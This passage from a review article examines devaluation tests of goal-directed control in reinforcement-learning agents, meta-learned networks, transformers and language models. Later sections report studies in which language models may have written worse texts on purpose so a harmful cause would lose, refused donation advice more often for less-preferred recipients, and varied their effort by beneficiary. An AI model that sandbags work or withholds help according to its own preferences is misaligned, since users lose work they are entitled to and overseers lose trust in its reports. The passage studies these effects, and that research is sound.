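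Wan and colleagues tried clearing the buffer when the reward changed, although they had to tell the agent when to clear it. The model then learned the correct reward for T1 but lost its knowledge of the rest of the space, including the reward at T2. This is called catastrophic forgetting. All of a network's predictions share the same weights, so training it only on samples from around T1 also changes its predictions elsewhere. A table doesn't have this problem because correcting one entry doesn't change the others.

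DreamerV2 probably has a further difficulty when its buffer contains only experience from near T1, where the agent is confined. Its policy trains on imagined sequences that start from situations in the buffer. If the model is accurate, these sequences never leave the area around T1, so the policy gets no practice at going to T2. PlaNet has no such policy to retrain, since it makes a new plan each time it acts.

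PlaNet had a world model and planned with it before every move, yet it didn't respond to the changed outcome. A short search is unlikely to be the reason, because PlaNet searched 50 steps ahead and reaching a target takes about 25 actions on average. When it kept its old data, it resembled the rats that pressed for a drink they no longer needed because they had not yet learned its new value. But those rats had no experience of the new value, whereas PlaNet had plenty of experience with the changed outcome, mixed with older experience that contradicted it.

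### Forgetting only what has changed

One way to avoid catastrophic forgetting is to limit how much the model's predictions for different states share parameters. Wan and colleagues modified linear Dyna, a simpler relative of these agents that describes each state by a few features shared only with similar states, so learning about T1 hardly affects predictions about T2. The original version still failed on Mountain Car because it planned from artificial states that never occur. When they made it plan from states it had visited, it came close to the best possible reward in phase 2, even when half of the actions had random effects. A version with neural networks did not adapt with any of the settings they tried.

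Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved the problem for neural networks by changing which samples the replay buffer deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest sample when it is full, wherever that sample came from. Theirs deletes the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood as the new one. When the agent experiences the lower reward at T1, the new samples replace the old ones from T1, while the samples from T2 stay in the buffer.

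To do this, the agent has to know which states are close together. During an early period of random movement, it trains a network $f$ that turns each state into a list of numbers. For a state $s$, a state $s'$ one action away, and a random set of other states $\bar{s}$, the network minimises

$$\lVert f(s) - f(s')\rVert^2 + \Big(\beta - \sum_{\bar{s}} \lVert f(s) - f(\bar{s})\rVert^2\Big)^2.$$

The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and the second keeps the others apart by holding their total squared distance near a fixed number $\beta$. After this training, $f$ stays fixed. When a new sample arrives, the agent finds the stored samples within a certain distance of it and deletes the oldest of them if there are too many.

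With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and on a small grid presented as an image. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 samples at the end of phase 2, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted too. DreamerV2's estimate of the reward at T1 was about 1, which is correct. With a large ordinary buffer it was about 2.5, the average we would expect if half of the samples from T1 were old. With a small ordinary buffer, the estimate for T1 was right, but the model no longer predicted the reward at T2 correctly.

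On the small grid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers also came close to the best possible reward in phase 2, but only for a while. During that time, most of their samples from T1 were new, and they still had enough old samples from elsewhere. As phase 2 went on, new samples replaced the old ones and the agents got worse. An experimenter who tested them only during the good period would have called them adaptive, so the result can depend on when the test is run, just as it can depend on the length of an extinction test.

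These agents plan as they did before, so the result depends on how they manage their memory buffers. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested this repair only with changes in reward, in environments that are easy to explore by moving at random. If the connections between places changed as well, the agent would have to relearn which states are close together. They also point out that tasks with longer routes may require better planning, which a better buffer cannot provide.

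Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the world model instead. Their agent sorts states into groups with similar rewards and learns a separate model for each group. In every run it formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. It also learns to recognise rewards that don't fit what it has seen so far. When the reward at T1 changes to 1, the agent identifies the group that the unexpected reward belongs to, deletes that group's old samples and retrains only that group's model. The other models don't change, so the agent keeps what it learned about T2.

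Three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time as one. A second version shares most of the network and separates only the parts that predict reward, so it needs about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. In tests with Dyna, both versions adapted, and much faster than an agent with the local-forgetting buffer. PlaNet and Dreamer also adapted faster with the shared-network version. The results were similar in two harder variants of LoCA, one with noisy rewards and one that also had a slippery area around T1 in phase 2.

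The method suits LoCA unusually well, however, because rewards divide the space neatly into three parts and the change produces a reward the agent has never received before. If many places gave the same reward, or if T1 began to give a reward already familiar from elsewhere, the change would be harder to detect and the grouping less useful. The local-forgetting buffer works without detecting changes, since it replaces old samples in any area the agent revisits.

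### Newer agents, different changes

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2018 to 2020, so their failures are weak evidence about what current agents can do. A brief search found no LoCA test of two widely used successors, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 among the versions of Dreamer, but they took their Dreamer settings from the 2023 experiments with DreamerV2, so their results are not a clear test of DreamerV3.

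DreamerV3 still trains its policy on imagined experience. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adds automatic retraining when conditions become unfamiliar and keeps DreamerV3's original setting of 15 imagined steps. Information about a target 25 actions away can therefore affect the policy at the agent's starting point only through learned values, which may be out of date.

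Other recent work studies the same conflict between old and new data, but in settings where the effects of actions change. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that replay their whole history with agents that replay only recent experience, using simulated robots that undergo changes like a damaged motor or a different load. It finds that the size of a change is not enough to decide which is better. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3 that monitors its prediction errors. When it detects a change, it discards old experience but keeps the part of the network that interprets its inputs.

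A robot with a damaged motor can reasonably discard old experience, because the damage affects it almost everywhere and it can quickly collect new data. In LoCA, discarding old experience could erase what the agent knows about T2, because all its new data comes from around T1.

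## Networks that adapt from context

PlaNet and DreamerV2 could respond to a lower reward only by retraining, which changes their networks' weights. A network can also adapt with fixed weights if its input includes a record of what has happened so far, which is part of its context. A trained network whose weights no longer change is called a frozen policy, and only its input and internal activity can alter its behavior.

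### Training a network to learn

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks. In the simplest family, each task gave the network 100 choices between two options, each with its own fixed probability of reward. These probabilities changed between tasks. At each step, the network's input included its last action and the resulting reward. Its internal activity carried this information forward until the experimenters reset it for the next task.

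The reward also went to a model-free training algorithm, which adjusted the weights $\theta$ to increase the total reward averaged over tasks:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\theta}(\,\cdot \mid x_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, x_t).$$

Here $m$ is a task drawn from the family $\mathcal{D}$, and $x_t$ is what the network observes at step $t$. The second expression means that each action can depend on everything that has happened in the current task. The algorithm makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the network had predicted. The better option differs from task to task, so no fixed choice does well across the family. The network can get more reward by trying both options and then favouring the more rewarding one, so training produces weights that make it do this.

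After training the networks on 20,000 tasks, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested them on 300 new tasks. The best networks found the better option and lost less reward in the process than two standard algorithms for such problems. When the researchers removed reward from the input, performance fell to chance. Since the weights were frozen, the learning within each task took place in the networks' activity.

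A network's ability to adapt depends on the tasks it has trained on. Networks trained on pairs of linked options, where one option's chance of reward was always 1 minus the other's, did better on such pairs. But this training made them worse when the two chances were independent, perhaps because they treated a lack of reward from one option as evidence for the other.

### Model-based choices from model-free training

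In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) trained a network of this kind on the two-step task, in which a first choice leads to one of two second screens. Each first option led to its usual screen 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, with a 2.5% chance before each round that these odds would swap. The researchers trained the network on 10,000 games of 100 rounds each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more.

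The network made purely model-based choices on this task, whereas people typically show a mixture of model-based and model-free choices. The network's prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based learner ($r^2 = 0.89$). The part of a model-free learner's errors that differed from the model-based learner's explained almost none of the variation in the network's errors.

The training algorithm was model-free throughout, so a network's training method does not determine what kind of control it learns. Wang and colleagues had already found the same pattern in a simpler version of the game. *Been There, Done That* (2018), which adds a memory of past episodes to such networks, describes that result as remarkable. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports a model-based pattern in a language model that encountered the game only as text.

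The network may have chosen as a planner would without planning, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016. The odds of reaching each screen after a given first choice never changed, so the network could have done equally well by tracking which screen was currently better and always making the same first choice for that screen, like Akam and colleagues' latent-state learner.

The prediction errors do not distinguish a planner from a latent-state learner, because with enough practice both would give the two first options nearly the same values. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also analyzed how rewards from several earlier rounds affected each choice, and they say this analysis rules out one model-free explanation. But a latent-state learner also uses earlier rounds to work out which screen is better.

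The network had many chances to learn such a rule. A million rounds of training contain about 25,000 swaps at a rate of 2.5% per round, while a rat facing its first devaluation has had no comparable practice.

### Working out the route before it is needed

Researchers can also look for planning inside the network. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) did this with a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. A transformer represents each input item as a list of numbers, and each layer updates these numbers with information from other items through a process called attention.

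Fang and Rajan trained the network to predict the best action at an agent's current location in a maze. The input was a record of mostly random exploration of the maze, followed by the current location. Each step in the record listed the agent's location, action, next location and reward. The network learned from correct answers rather than from reward, so the experiment shows what a frozen network can compute but not what model-free training produces.

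Some mazes were grids of 25 squares with a reward on one square. Others were trees with seven levels and up to 127 places, with the reward at the end of a branch. Each maze had new random codes for its places, so the weights could not already contain the route to the reward.

In new grids, the network came close to the best possible score once the record included a single visit to the reward. Q-learning did much worse, even though it trained on the same record until it stopped improving. In two tests where the record showed only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest route more than 60% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

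Fang and Rajan first looked for signs of model-free control by trying to read the value of the agent's location from the network's activity. In trees, this worked only within two or three steps of the reward, although the agent can be up to 12 steps away. In grids it worked well, but better if they assumed that value fell with straight-line distance instead of the number of moves. The agent could not move diagonally, so the activity probably reflected the layout of the grid more than a stored value.

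The researchers then checked whether the network searched along the route when it had to choose. Such a search needs information about the steps between the agent's location and the goal. But the network's choice depended mainly on memories of places near the agent and near the reward. When they blocked attention from the current location to memories of the places in between, the network still chose correctly.

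The network seems to do much of the computation while it processes the record. In grids, it arranges the remembered places into something like a map, then calculates the direction of the goal and moves that way. In trees, the best move is usually back towards the root, except at the six places on the path from the root to the reward where the agent has to take a branch. The network appears to mark the remembered steps that lie on this path. When choosing a move, it checks whether any marked step involves its current location. If so, it takes the branch towards the reward, and otherwise it moves back towards the root.

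Fang and Rajan classify these strategies as neither model-free nor model-based, because the network neither follows stored values nor searches along a path when it chooses. This classification depends on defining model-based control narrowly, as search at the time of choice. To mark the path in a tree, the network has to connect one step with the next, as a planner does, but it does this before the choice. The successor learner that updates its table through replay is hard to classify for a similar reason.

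The evidence against the standard strategies also has gaps. Fang and Rajan used a linear formula to look for values, which could miss a value that the network represents nonlinearly. They also blocked attention in only one layer at a time, so information about the route might have influenced the choice through another layer. They point out that training on other tasks might produce more conventional planning.

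Work done in advance can become out of date, but these experiments did not test this because the reward stayed in the same place throughout each record. An experimenter could test it by adding a final step in which the agent reaches the goal and finds nothing, then checking whether the network still heads there. In this transformer, items in the record can draw only on earlier items, so the new step could not erase marks on the old ones. The network would have to disregard those marks when choosing.

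### Objects passed but never sought

Fang and Rajan's network had a record of the maze in its context. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a network saw the relevant information only in training and must rely on its weights. They argue that current AI systems mostly fail at latent learning, which they define as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful for a different task later.

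Suppose a network trains on some material $x$ together with a task $t$, and learns the correct response $f(x,t)$. It has also learned to perform another task, $t'$, on other material. The test of latent learning is whether it can give the response $f(x,t')$ when $x$ is no longer in its context. For a network that has trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and on questions about whom Plato taught, Lampinen and colleagues predict:

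| Question | Sentence in context | Sentence seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

One experiment tested whether a transformer could reverse facts it had learned. It used invented facts about 1,000 entities, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that "fep are meeker than dax". The transformer trained on 20,000 facts and on the reversals of all but 200 of them. An eighth of the training examples contained a fact and its reversal together. The transformer learned the 200 facts in their original direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in its context. But it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals when it had to rely on its weights.

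A second test used 4,096 codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. The network was trained on every code's full definition, but for some codes it was never trained to encode certain symbols. It could later encode those symbols if the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it failed to encode them, even though it could recite those parts of the definition from memory.

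The maze task is closer to the experiments with rats. Each maze contained 20 objects, and a cue indicated which one the agent had to find. During training, the agent had to find only 15 of them, though it often passed the other five. In the test, it had to go to one of those five. Lampinen and colleagues trained one agent by reinforcement learning on images of 3,072 mazes, and another to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn with text characters. Both agents also learned to predict or reconstruct what they saw, so they could not ignore the five objects.

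The agents were much worse at finding these five objects than the 15 they had practised with, even when they had to reach those 15 from new starting points. They reached some of the five, but an agent can do that just by exploring.

### Bringing the past back into context

Lampinen and colleagues then trained and tested networks that received past experiences in their context. For a missing reversal, for example, the context could include a training document with the original fact. It always included at least one relevant document or episode, usually with some irrelevant ones. They call this oracle retrieval because the network does not have to find the right memory itself.

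| Test | Weights only | With retrieval | With retrieval, but no training examples that reward learning from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reversals | Near zero | High | About 12% |
| Unpractised parts of a code | Near zero | High | About 6% |
| Objects never sought | Low | Better, but far from perfect | Fails, in the reinforcement-learning version |

Retrieving irrelevant documents did not help with the reversals, so the benefit did not come merely from longer or more varied input. Training on much larger batches of examples did not help with the reversals or the codes either.

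Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to how training changes the weights. If an agent passes a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid, training improves the actions it takes when the cue is "blue pyramid", but doesn't make the sphere's location available when the cue is "red sphere". If the whole trip is in the agent's context, the network can use the new goal to pick out the relevant part.

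The last column of the table shows that having the information in context is not enough. In the reversal task, the networks in that column still received the relevant documents during training and testing, but their other training examples no longer showed a fact and its reversal together. A network also has to learn to use its context flexibly, and examples that pair a fact with its reversal seem to teach this.

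Networks can sometimes generalize flexibly from what is stored in their weights, too. In another test, they answered many reversed questions correctly without retrieval when similar entities shared the same properties. A network that has learned that most birds have wings can guess that eagles do too. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge earlier studies in which language models combined facts from separate training documents, though usually with little success. Another approach is to generate reversed facts or routes to other goals during training, but then someone has to predict which will be useful.

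### The rats had no oracle

The agent that passes an object without seeking it resembles Spence and Lippitt's rats, which walked past food and water when they wanted neither. Once hungry or thirsty, those rats went to the correct side without any reminder of an earlier trip. Lampinen and colleagues used a retrieval system that selected past episodes relevant to the test, which required information that a rat at the start of a maze does not have. For the agent trained by imitation, they also had to select episodes that began at or near its current location. The results show that a network can use the right memory when it receives one, but they don't show that it could find that memory itself.

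The difference between rats and networks may also be smaller than this comparison suggests. The agents were always looking for another object when they passed the five test objects. The rats in Spence and Lippitt's later experiment were thirsty and looking for water when they came across food, and they too failed to go to the food when hungry. A fairer comparison would let an agent explore without a goal before asking it to find something.

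Lampinen and colleagues suggest that animals use episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, to recall experiences when they become useful. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for episodic memory, impairs latent learning in some studies but not in others. Episodic memory may therefore contribute to latent learning without being the only way to achieve it.

### Two ways to deliver the new value

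These results complicate devaluation tests on networks, because the experimenter can change an outcome's value through either the weights or the context. Suppose a network has learned that Left leads to room A and food, and Right leads to room B and water. The experimenter could train it further in room A, where the food now brings no reward. The new weights might change what the network does in room A, but it might still choose Left first. The experimenter could instead freeze the weights and add to the context a record of an unrewarded visit to room A. If the network has learned to use such records, it may go Right. The same network would then look habitual in the first test and goal-directed in the second.

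The source of the network's information about the route also matters. In Lampinen and colleagues' maze, the cue that made an object worth finding was always in the context, but without retrieval the agent had to get the route from its weights, and it usually failed. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network also relied on its weights for where each option led and on its context for the latest rewards, yet it adapted. Practice may explain the difference, since that network's training included thousands of reward swaps, while the maze agent had never had to seek the five objects.

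An experimenter could therefore put the route in either the weights or the context, and independently do the same with the new value. The record of the devaluation should begin inside room A, so that it leaves out the choice being tested. A control network should receive a record of the same length in which a different outcome loses its value.

This kind of network keeps learning during the test even when its weights are frozen, because each unrewarded trip adds to its context. Its first choice is therefore the cleanest evidence, as it is for a model-free learner in a maze. An experimenter can observe a rat's first choice only once, but can repeat a network's as often as necessary by restoring its original context and internal activity after each choice.

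## Language models offered outcomes they prefer

An experimenter could devalue an outcome for a language model with a single sentence. The model would first learn that one response earns gold coins and another earns silver coins. The experimenter would then write that gold coins are now worthless and check which response the model gives. Gillan and colleagues tested people online in much the same way, by telling them that the container for one colour of coin was full.

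The result would be harder to interpret than it was with people. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a sentence that calls gold coins worthless can work as an instruction to stop collecting them. The sentence doesn't name a response, so a model that stops making only the response that earns gold must have linked that response to the coins. But a goal-directed action also depends on what the outcome is worth to the agent, and if the model stops because it is following an instruction, the coins may never have been worth anything to it.

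Unlike rats, language models also learn from an enormous amount of text about people, including textbooks that explain devaluation experiments. A model may therefore give the response that its training text makes likely, without anything inside it that resembles the process in a person. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this the extrapolation explanation. It could account for either result in a devaluation test. A model extrapolating from text about sensible people would stop working for worthless coins, while one extrapolating from text about habits would carry on after long practice.

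Schulz and Scheuber tested how far extrapolation could explain the results of a published study of anxiety. In that study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after a story about a traumatic event, and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three language models from other developers what a person would score after reading each text. None recognised the study, but all three predicted the rise, the fall and the approximate size of each. GPT-4 may still have had something like anxiety, since a model in that state could give the same answers, but the scores don't show whether it did. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies of psychiatric or similar states in machines, and none of those that used models trained on text had ruled out extrapolation.

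### Essays for a good cause

An experimenter can avoid the announcement by using preferences that a model already has. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They counted a model as preferring an outcome if it tended to pick that outcome when it had to choose.

Each model chose between pairs of outcomes from four groups. In three of the groups, the outcomes were lives saved: people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth group consisted of political policies. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility $u$ for every outcome with a Thurstonian model, which in its usual form gives the probability of choosing outcome $i$ over outcome $j$ as

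$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability, and the variances $\sigma^2$ allow for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. If both variances are 0.5, an outcome with a utility 1 unit higher is chosen about 84% of the time.

On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation. Saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. In GPT-5.4 mini's ranking of species, saving 60 humans came first and saving one cockroach was near the bottom.

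The models then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote two texts for the same task, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided which text was better.

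Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is close to chance. The researchers also used the same tasks and judges to compare other changes to the prompt:

| Text expected to differ | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Model urged to do its best | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
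| Model called "world-class" | Model called "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These rates exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. The effect of preference was unreliable in all 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the model to do its best improved the text in 25 of them.

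The models could therefore produce work that the judges could recognize as better. They were not already doing their best for every outcome, since the urged texts beat a baseline in which winning would fund a healthcare project at a children's hospital. Texts written for preferred outcomes did no better than that baseline (48.6%). Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference, and a larger gap in utility between two outcomes did not reliably make the preferred one more likely to win.

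The results with harmful outcomes show that the models didn't simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor. They may have written worse texts so that the harmful cause would lose, which would be goal-directed. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so harmful words may trigger a reluctant response regardless of what the text would bring about. A version of the omission test, in which the sponsor funds the harmful cause only if the model's text loses, could help separate the two explanations. A model that acts to prevent the harm should then write better, while one that reacts to the words should still write worse.

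### How close this comes to devaluation

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment makes the same central comparison as a devaluation test. The task and its stated connection to the outcome stay the same, and only the outcome's worth to the model differs. The outcome also never arrives, so the model can't learn from it during the test.

The models did not write better texts for outcomes they preferred, which suggests that a model can choose an outcome consistently without working harder to bring it about. This is not evidence of a habit, because nobody had trained the models to earn these outcomes. They first encountered the connection between writing and the outcome in the prompt, and they would have written the essay anyway because the prompt asked for one.

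The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real, or that more effort would change who won. A rat learns from experience that pressing brings pellets, whereas the models had only one sentence as evidence. But the lives in the choice task were just as hypothetical, so to explain the results, this doubt would have to affect effort more than choices. The most advanced models might behave differently, but Zhou and Ackerman did not test them, partly because of the cost.

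Many texts describe people who work harder for a cause they care about. If preferred outcomes had led the models to write better essays, the models might have been imitating such people. Extrapolation from training text is a less obvious explanation for the result actually found.

### Good advice, uneven effort

Preferences predict some of models' behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five advanced models ranked possible recipients of donations. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, which of two recipients a user should give money to. The advice closely matched the models' preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 across 72 recipients.

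However, asking a model which organisation it prefers is very similar to asking it which one deserves the money. A model that has learned to speak well of one organisation will name it in answer to both questions, even if it doesn't want the organisation to receive anything.

The models' refusals are more informative because the models weren't told to refuse. They often declined to give donation advice, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when asked about recipients they preferred less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. When both recipients ranked low, refusals rose by more than the two separate effects would predict.

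Slama and colleagues also tested whether the models performed better when the work would benefit a recipient they preferred. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed a weak effect in the opposite direction, and the other two showed no clear effect. Even the strongest effect was less than one percentage point, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On harder tasks that involved searching the web or solving security puzzles, the researchers found no effect, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

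Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned from the training data rather than the pursuit of a goal. They also suggest that training models to be helpful might hide an effect of preference when a task is presented as helping a user. They limited the models' reasoning as far as they could, so they measured fairly automatic responses.

*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence that effort can depend on who benefits. Models persisted for different lengths of time in a task that led to a donation, depending on the recipient. Persistence is closer than essay quality to what lever-pressing experiments measure in rats, so this result makes it unsafe to generalise from Zhou and Ackerman's essays to every kind of effort.

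A recipient's name could affect a model's persistence by indicating what its work will bring about, or by acting as a cue that triggers more or less persistent behaviour through association. Comparing different recipients changes both the expected outcome and the cue. A devaluation test would keep the name and change what the recipient is worth, so an unchanged association with the name could not explain a drop in effort.

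### A devaluation test with a copy that only reads about it

Schulz and Scheuber propose a fuller devaluation test for language-model agents to find out whether an agent could help explain compulsive behaviour in people. In a 2011 experiment by Gillan and others, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did, and knew less about which response earned which outcome. The patients' goal-directed control might be weak, as de Wit and colleagues suspect after failing five times to produce habits, or their habits might be too strong.

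In the proposed experiment, an agent learns by trial and error to respond to cues for rewards. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless and tests both copies without feedback. The two explanations predict different results for an agent that keeps responding:

| Explanation | Which copies keep responding | Knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the link from cue to response |
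|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Both, to a similar degree | Poor | Keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Only the copy with long training | Intact | Stops responding |

The copies are identical at the start, so a difference between them must come from the training. If only the copy trained for longer keeps responding, the briefly trained copy shows that this kind of agent can adjust to the devaluation. The agents get no feedback during the test, so they can't learn from it, just as rats can't when they are tested in extinction. Asking the agents which outcome each response earns shows whether an agent kept responding because it had never learned the connection.

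The experimenter can devalue the outcome by announcing the change or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. An announcement makes the agent more likely to have the new information, but raises the problem of obedience again. The silent method avoids that problem, but the agent must then encounter the coins without making the response that used to earn them, just as a rat eats pellets in a cage with no lever.

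Researchers may be able to change an outcome's worth to a model without words by steering, which means adding a fixed change to the model's internal activity while it runs. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used steering to produce positive and negative states that left no trace in the visible text, and these changed the models' choices in proportion to the states' strength. When one model could control the steering with tools, it removed negative states but did not seek positive ones.

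*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes using such states as rewards in a maze. A model would receive positive steering for reaching Gold and negative steering for reaching Mold, then take a test without steering. The experimenter would then swap the two kinds of steering and retrain and retest the model. The model would learn about the swap by going through the maze, so this is not yet a devaluation test. An experimenter could instead pair Gold with negative steering outside the maze, then see whether the model avoids Gold on its first return.

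Extrapolation from training text could still explain a trained agent's behavior, so Schulz and Scheuber add a control called a told copy, which is the same model before the training, with the whole training history described in its context. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the experimenter can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. If only the trained agent keeps responding, the training had an effect that the description did not.

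Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter has to show that the told copy can use such a description, since a small model may not be able to. Even a capable model may use information in its context more flexibly than information in its weights, as Lampinen and colleagues found. The told copy might therefore adjust to the devaluation when the trained agent does not, even though both have the same information and neither has a habit. It would help to ask the trained agent which response earns which outcome, because it might be unable to use what it learned in training even to answer that question.

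Silencing the link from cue to response is another way to deal with extrapolation. The agent receives the same text before and after the silencing, so a change in its response can't come from a change in the text. This is the machine equivalent of silencing the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent's unrelated abilities were intact, in case the silencing had damaged it more generally.

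Schulz and Scheuber have not run this experiment, and a brief search found no one else who has. An earlier study by Schulz suggests that training the copies, at least, is practical. He trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model. The two copies in each pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs.

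*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) studied the related question of whether models give up a goal when a better one is available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The current goal becomes less attractive only by comparison with the alternatives, so this isn't a devaluation test. The few switches also don't necessarily show a failure to respond to value, since an agent that has nearly reached a goal may do well to finish it.

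### Reading a map from the agent's activity

Researchers may be able to find out what information an agent encodes without relying on its answers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that had to reach a goal square in grids drawn with text characters. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity what each square contained.

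The better kind of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its map often placed the agent or the goal in several neighbouring squares at once, but even in the largest grids, its best estimate for each was on average less than two squares from the true position.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. Of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. A test based only on behaviour would count these moves as failures to pursue the goal, but the agent may have been heading for where it took the goal to be.

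The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a map with random errors of the same size would make wrong moves look right, since any inaccurate map will do so for some moves. Across all moves, the real grid also explained the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

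Another probe tested whether the model's activity contained plans. Before the model began to reason, the probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time and its next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guesses. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five or more moves. The activity therefore contains some information about later moves that can't be inferred from the next move alone.

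But a probe can find information that the agent doesn't use. To check whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the model had relied on the information where the probes found it, replacing the activity in a single layer there should have changed its moves, but it didn't. The replacement had an effect only when it covered every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move.

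The silencing experiment would be similarly difficult, because researchers would have to find the link from cue to response and switch it off without affecting the agent's knowledge of outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current networks rarely keep such functions in separate parts.

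## What passing or failing shows about having a goal

Researchers who cannot find a goal in an agent's internal activity have to infer it from what the agent does. This is difficult because, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out, the same action can come from goal-directed control, from habit or from both together. A devaluation test narrows the possibilities, but how far depends partly on whether the agent could learn about the change:

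| Agent | How the value changed | Could the agent learn of it? | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats with a lever and a chain | One food made them sick | Yes | Less of the action that had earned it | A plain stimulus-response link, a stored action value |
| Rats with a two-way lever | They ate their fill of one food | Yes, while eating | Fewer pushes in that food's direction | The same, and attraction to the lever |
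| Rats trained when thirsty | Free access to water | No, if they had only drunk the solution when thirsty | Kept pressing | An automatic effect of thirst on pressing |
| Overtrained mice | They drank their fill of one flavour | Yes | Kept pressing, but less when a drug silenced part of the striatum | Ignorance of what the lever produced |
| Students earning money | One outcome began to cost money | Yes, though some misunderstood | Most stopped earning it | Habit as the usual result of three days' practice |
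| Simulated successor learner | Food became worthless | Yes, in room A | Went to the other room | The idea that only planners pass |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2 | Less reward at one target | Only partly, because old data remained | Did not adapt | The idea that a world model guarantees a pass |
| Language models writing for a sponsor | Preferred or less preferred causes | Yes, from the prompt | Equally good texts | A large effect of preference on writing quality |

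The pass on the two-way lever test is the most informative because it rules out three simpler explanations, but the rats may still have looked up a stored prediction of food instead of planning. The failures are harder to interpret. The rats trained when thirsty had not learned the outcome's new value, and the deep agents confused it with the old one, so neither failure shows that the behavior was habitual.

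### Belief and desire

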